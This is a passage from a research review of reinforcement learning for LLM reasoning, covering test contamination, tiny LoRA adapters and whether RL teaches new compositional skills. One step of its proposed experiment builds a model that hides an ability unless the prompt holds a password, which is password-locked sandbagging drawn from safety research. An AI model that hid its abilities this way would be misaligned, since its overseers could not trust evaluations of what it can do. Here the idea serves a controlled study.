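where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually earned more than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on 5-step problems and no reliable gain on 10-step ones. Rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

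### Does contamination explain the gains?

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped on MATH500 because they led Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. The truncated problems are strong evidence that Qwen remembers the test, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gain. The arithmetic problems differed from MATH500 in both subject and reward, and Qwen's habit of predicting the output of Python code may not help with long decimals. Random rewards could therefore have failed there because Qwen had no useful habit for them to strengthen.

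Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar test questions changed, which would make a memorised answer wrong. However, the model stopped using code when the same questions were given a different story. It may have memorised methods for familiar kinds of question as well as some of the answers.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training with incorrect rewards also improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B, and treats this as evidence that Qwen3 had seen the test questions before. However, Qwen3 showed weaker signs of memorised answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the difference between model families could have other causes.

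Contamination is a much less convincing explanation for gains from correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of 272 truncated Minerva Math problems. Yet when Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,209 other problems, its score rose from 11.0% to 33.8% on Minerva Math and from 6.7% to 14.6% on AIME 2025. In the Thinking Machines experiments, Llama models also improved with correct rewards, although Llama-3.1-8B could complete very few truncated MATH500 problems. Some of these gains still come from format.

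### What this means for small adapters

These problems may affect most studies of small adapters. Morris and colleagues obtained their best-known results with Qwen2.5 on GSM8K. Anantha and colleagues also used a Qwen2.5 model, and *Tina* (2025), an earlier study of reasoning with LoRA, used a small Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. If random rewards, a single problem or a prompt can produce much of the gain on such models, it is less surprising that training 13 parameters can too. Learning to finish an answer or to use code more often takes very little information.

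The results across tests fit the explanation that answer format and previously seen questions account for part of the gain. In the TinyLoRA experiments, training 13 parameters recovered the whole gain on GSM8K but very little of it on Minerva Math, where the format reward also recovered only a small share and memory of the test questions could hardly help. This evidence is only suggestive, because the TinyLoRA and format-reward experiments used different models and the TinyLoRA baselines are inconsistent.

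Results with rank-1 adapters are less vulnerable to contamination. Thinking Machines found that these adapters matched full fine-tuning on both Llama and Qwen models, and on both AIME 2025 and older problems. Contamination would raise the scores of both methods, so it doesn't necessarily bias a comparison between them. But it can make a test too easy to show what the adapter fails to learn.

### Controls for a convincing study

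Several studies from 2026 apply some of the necessary controls. According to Lyu, one found that most of the apparent gain on mathematics disappeared when a lenient grader replaced a strict one. Two others gave each model a suitable prompt format and found that part of the gain remained. Another adapted all the models, including the base models, to the form of each test before comparing them, and most of the difference between them disappeared. That adaptation used reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that the untrained models were equally good.

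A convincing study of small updates would combine these controls:

- **A well-tuned prompt.** The base model should get several prompts, with and without worked examples and the chat format, and the researchers should choose the best one on separate problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined the baselines in papers on reinforcement learning, argue that a trained model should at least beat prompting with a few examples.
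- **A check on grading.** Both models' answers should go through a strict grader and a lenient one. The study should also report how many answers were unreadable, repetitive or unfinished.
- **Uninformative rewards.** The same adapter should train once with a format reward and once with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes random rewards as a way to find out what a model can already do.
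- **New problems.** The tests should include problems published after the model's training data ended, or newly generated ones that resemble the training task. Truncated questions can reveal whether a model remembers the older tests.
- **Several model families.** At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, preferably one with public training data, such as OLMo.

No published study of adapters with only a few parameters seems to have used all of these controls. Kulkarni and colleagues come closest, testing ten models from several families against both sampled and greedy baselines. Repeating their experiments with rewards for format alone and with random rewards would show how much of the gain from a 16-parameter update depends on rewarding correct answers.

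## Can reinforcement learning teach new skills, and does that take more parameters?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has in ways it almost never managed before. The best evidence comes from invented tasks, because the model can't have seen them in pretraining and researchers can teach it the parts separately. In several of these experiments, though, the model never earned a reward, so it learned nothing. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of trained parameters on such a task, so it is still unknown whether a new skill needs a larger adapter than an old one.

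### Learning to nest functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes adjacent duplicate letters, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts each letter in quotation marks. The names don't indicate what the functions do.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model solved problems that each used one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. They then trained it on its own correct answers, a method called rejection fine-tuning (RFT), but removed the definitions from the prompts so that it had to memorise what each function does. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on problems from the other. The model had therefore learned every function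 in the test but had not been trained to combine them.

| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs of functions | 15% | under 3% |
| GRPO on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

After GRPO on pairs, the model also solved about 15% of problems with four nested functions, up from 1%.

More reliable use of single functions can't explain these results. GRPO on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%. If nesting caused no extra difficulty, the model should have solved about 81% of pairs (0.9²) and 73% of triples (0.9³). It solved far fewer, so it must have lacked the ability to handle nesting. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the errors on triples. Without GRPO on pairs, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it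 in over a third. After GRPO on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in a single function.

Yuan and colleagues also call their pass@k results clear evidence of a new skill. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. But the lead can also grow when training only makes a model more likely to do something it could already do. If training raised a model's success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% per attempt, its lead would be 0.09 points with one attempt and 54 points with 1,024. With 100,000 attempts, the lead would nearly vanish.

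Nesting may also not have been new to this model. Llama's pretraining code must have included many nested functions. The first stage trained it only on single functions, which may have taught it to apply one function and stop. GRPO on pairs could then have restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. A simple way to check would be to put a worked example of a nested call in the prompt.

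The skill carried over to Countdown, a different task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had practised the basic arithmetic solved 17% of problems with three numbers. It solved about 20% after GRPO on single string functions, and 35% after GRPO that included pairs of them. A model with the same string training but no Countdown practice failed completely. String training can't have taught the model arithmetic, so it must have taught something more general, such as how to combine steps or to keep working until the last one.

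### When does a more reliable skill become a new one?

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each of which succeeds independently of the others, and training raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the whole task rises from about 1% to 36%:

$$0.80^{20} \approx 0.012 \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.358$$

Whether a sampling test counts this as a new skill depends on the length of the task. The base model completes the task about once in 87 attempts. With 256 attempts it would succeed at least once 95% of the time, so the ability would count as already present. If the task instead takes 100 steps, the base model completes it about once in 5 billion attempts and the trained model once in 169. The ability would then count as new, although training changed the same thing in both cases.

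The difference between the two models matters to someone who needs the 100-step task done. Still, it seems clearer to say that training made an old skill more reliable, and to call a skill new only when better individual steps can't explain the result. By that standard, nesting functions is a better candidate for a new skill than completing a long chain.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, Wang and colleagues tested how far a model can get by improving only at individual steps. They invented four systems of algebra, including one based on a cipher machine with three wheels, where combining A,C,Z with B,B,C gives B,D,B because each letter moves the matching wheel along the alphabet. They used GRPO to train six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 training steps on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations.

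After training, the models solved 22.6% of the problems that they had failed 128 times in a row before training, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The average success rate on these solved problems was about 60%. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted the success rate on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some of the improvement may have been in answer format, since the grader accepted only exact answers in a box and the models earned almost no reward at the start. After training, the Llama and Gemma models were worse at some operations that they had mastered, while the Qwen models lost little.

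Training on single steps was enough for the algebra problems but not for the tasks Yuan and colleagues used. The algebra problems apply one kind of operation repeatedly to a running result, so a model only has to keep repeating that step. Other tasks require a model to combine different skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), which studied mathematical problems, reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on separate skills above 69%, but the trained models still failed most problems that required two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not prepare a model to combine them.

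### Can training produce steps that pretraining never contained?

In most experiments, nobody knows exactly what the model saw in pretraining. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a model from scratch on invented rewriting rules. Suppose "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a". The pretraining examples apply one rule at a time, so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a".

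In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to shrink a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a". No pretraining example contained such a shortcut. The reward depended only on the final letter and the format of the steps, so the model could also earn it with an invalid shortcut.

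Before reinforcement learning, the model had 1,024 attempts at 16 problems on each of five levels of difficulty. It solved 62.5% of the easiest problems, 19% and 6% on the next two levels, and none on the two hardest. After training with GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The model first became better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps after about 12,500. By the end, most of the valid shortcuts were ones the model had used earlier in training.

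RFT improved the model faster at first but then stalled. It also produced many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by how each method treats a step that appears in both correct and wrong answers. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, and the step appears in $k^+$ of the correct answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. GRPO then changes the step's probability in proportion to

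$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two correct answers and five of six wrong ones, the difference between those rates is 1/2 − 5/6, or −0.33, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. RFT ignores the wrong answers and trains the model to copy everything in the correct ones, including the shortcut.

This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something, because the pretraining data is known, the shortcuts weren't in it, and a program checked every step. Each shortcut still combines rules the model had already learned, so training did not create the skill from nothing. The test was also small, with 16 problems per level. But Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. After GRPO, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find valid short solutions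 that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It could also apply the shortcuts to new variables, and it used one type of shortcut that the training problems had never required.

### Starting with no successes at all

GRPO can't learn from problems that the model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language whose programs can only remove colours from the front of a tape, add colours to the end, and choose what to do next. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a particular pattern, such as GGRBB.

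Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 100 test puzzles in this family, with 128 attempts at each. After 12,800 failures, we can say with 95% confidence that its average success rate was below about 0.023%. GRPO with a reward only for fully correct programs taught it nothing. A different schedule worked:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that the program passed. Almost no programs passed them all.
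2. The reward then changed to 1 for passing every test case and 0 otherwise. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs earned it.
3. The success rate then rose suddenly to almost 100%, and the trained model could solve the whole test set.

Training was still useful during the long flat period, though anyone who stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would produce at least one correct program in about half of the steps. Partial scores also carry more information than a right-or-wrong verdict. A score based on ten test cases has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits, compared with at most one bit for the verdict.

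The method did not solve a harder family of puzzles, where partial scores rose a little but no program ever passed every test. Preparing the model with easier puzzles worked only if they were closely related to the target puzzles. Practice on another kind of pattern matching led to near-complete mastery of the GGRBB family, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

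Sun and colleagues call the strategies new to the model because the language didn't exist before. However, finding a pattern by moving between a fixed set of states is a standard method in computer science, so pretraining may have taught Qwen the idea but not how to express it in this language. Still, thousands of attempts failed even though the prompt explained the language and included an example, so it is reasonable to call the result a new ability in practice.

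The same model also learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained separately on six types of simulation, including moving containers, gravity and several balls. When the test combined two types, 60% to 70% of its programs were correct, up from almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills was easier here than in *OMEGA* because pieces of code can be joined together. The model still failed almost completely on special cases that require a new insight, such as a ball whose path repeats exactly.

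### How far beyond its pretraining can a model go?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled everything their model had seen. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then trained copies of it with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

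On problems of the length seen in pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, a length the base model could occasionally solve. Training on much easier or much harder problems helped less. This may explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain with many attempts, since they used standard mathematics and programming tests that base models can already solve given enough attempts.

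Pretraining also had to include some of the basic material. Zhang and colleagues told the same kinds of problem through different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. If a story made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, GRPO could not teach the model to solve problems told that way. If it made up 1%, even if those were all two-operation problems, GRPO extended the skill to problems with 20 operations. The model is tiny, so these percentages probably don't apply to larger ones.

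Two studies reached more negative conclusions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic problems in which invented symbols replace the numbers, some better solved by working forwards and the rest by working backwards. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve short problems using one or both methods, then trained it with GRPO on longer ones. The model taught both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7%, mostly by learning which one to use. The model taught only to work forwards went from 57.0% to 58.3% and did not learn to work backwards.

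A further test used problems made of several linked parts. GRPO improved performance on problems with three to five parts when the supervised examples included two-part problems, but not when they included only single problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues trained on two-part problems, which their starting model sometimes solved. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on problems with at least three parts, where a model with no practice in linking parts would rarely earn a reward.

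Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, asked models to write programs that transform coloured grids, using 119 basic operations. After supervised training on single operations only, GRPO produced no correct two-operation programs. Supervised examples of two-operation programs helped, but only if no single operation could do the same job. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it 180 degrees, so a model learns nothing from it about combining operations. With 250 suitable examples, pass@64 on two-operation problems rose from 0% to 33.6%. GRPO then added about 2 percentage points to pass@64 but nothing when models had 256 or more attempts, and it did not help with longer programs.

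This task is harder to explore than the string-function task. Yuan and colleagues named the functions to apply in each problem, while Ma and Anand's models had to infer the operations from examples of grids before and after the change. The 119 operations form more than 14,000 ordered pairs, so a model that has never combined any is unlikely to find the right pair by chance.

*Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence from less artificial problems. It joins existing problems so that each one needs the answer to the one before. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the gains are evidence that practice on pairs carries over to longer chains rather than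 that the skill is new. Frontier systems proved long-open theorems in 2026, but they also relied on far more pretraining, other kinds of training and a great deal of computation per problem, so the proofs don't show what reinforcement learning alone contributed.

### Does a new skill need a larger adapter?

Among these studies, only Krishnamurthy and colleagues report using an adapter, and they tried only one size, LoRA at rank 64. It was large enough for the model to progress from linked problems with two parts to ones with five. Training the adapter failed when the model had never seen linked problems, but Ma and Anand's training failed in a similar situation even though it could change all the weights. A lack of rewards is therefore a more likely cause of the failure than a lack of parameters.

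The evidence for new skills seems to come mostly from full fine-tuning. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues lists an adapter in their settings, and their learning rates, 0.000001 and 0.0000005, were well below the 0.00001 that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used with LoRA.

Kazakov and Javat's comparison of adapter ranks on very hard mathematics problems comes closest to testing the effect of adapter size. But hard problems don't necessarily require new skills, and rank 1 did well only on Qwen, which was pretrained on a lot of mathematics.

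*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) argues that adapters are poorly suited to learning multi-step procedures. Adapters with ranks up to 128 scored about half as well as full fine-tuning at following such procedures in conversation. That training seems to have been supervised, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning. The scores fell from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128. If the adapters had been too small, a higher rank should have helped, so unsuitable training settings could explain part of the gap.

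The supervised experiments by Donoway and colleagues suggest that teaching a new skill with rewards could take more parameters, but how many would depend on what the model has to learn. To handle nested functions, the model may need only one general rule, which is to work out the inner function first and pass its result to the outer one. Learning that rule might take very few bits.

A collection of shortcuts could take much more space. In an alphabet of 26 letters, a shortcut that replaces three letters with one takes about 19 bits, so a thousand of them take about 19,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold only 11 of them, while a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could hold all thousand many times over. The shortcuts may need less space than this, because they follow from rules already in the frozen weights. So even if a skill is entirely new, a rank-1 adapter might be large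 enough, and the clearest differences would probably appear among much smaller updates.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A good experiment would compare a new skill with an old one on the same task. The string functions are suitable because a researcher can control what the model practises:

1. Teach a model all the functions with full supervised fine-tuning, so that the adapter doesn't have to store them.
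2. Prepare two versions of this model. One gets no practice with nested functions. The other learns to nest them and then learns to hide the ability unless the prompt contains a password, as in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Adjust the versions until both solve about the same small share of pairs without the password.
3. Train both versions on pairs with GRPO, using updates that range from 13 parameters through LoRA at ranks 1, 8 and 64 to full fine-tuning. Tune the learning rate separately for each size, repeat each run with several random seeds, and give every run the same number of sampled answers.
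4. Test all the models on unseen combinations of two to six functions, with one attempt and with 1,024.

For each version, the researcher could then plot the share of full fine-tuning's gain that an update recovers against the number of parameters it trains. If new skills take more parameters, the version that never practised nesting would need more of them to recover the same share. If the two curves coincide, the success of a small update would not be evidence that the model already had the skill.

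If a small adapter fails to learn a new skill from rewards, the researcher could train it again to imitate the fully fine-tuned model's answers. If that works, the adapter was large enough. Anantha and colleagues' method of adding tiny adapters one after another would also show whether a model can learn a new skill in small steps.

The experiment is worth repeating with the rewriting rules and a model pretrained from scratch, because Llama has seen nested functions in ordinary code. Researchers could also vary how many separate shortcuts the model needs for the rewriting task, to see whether learning more shortcuts requires more parameters.
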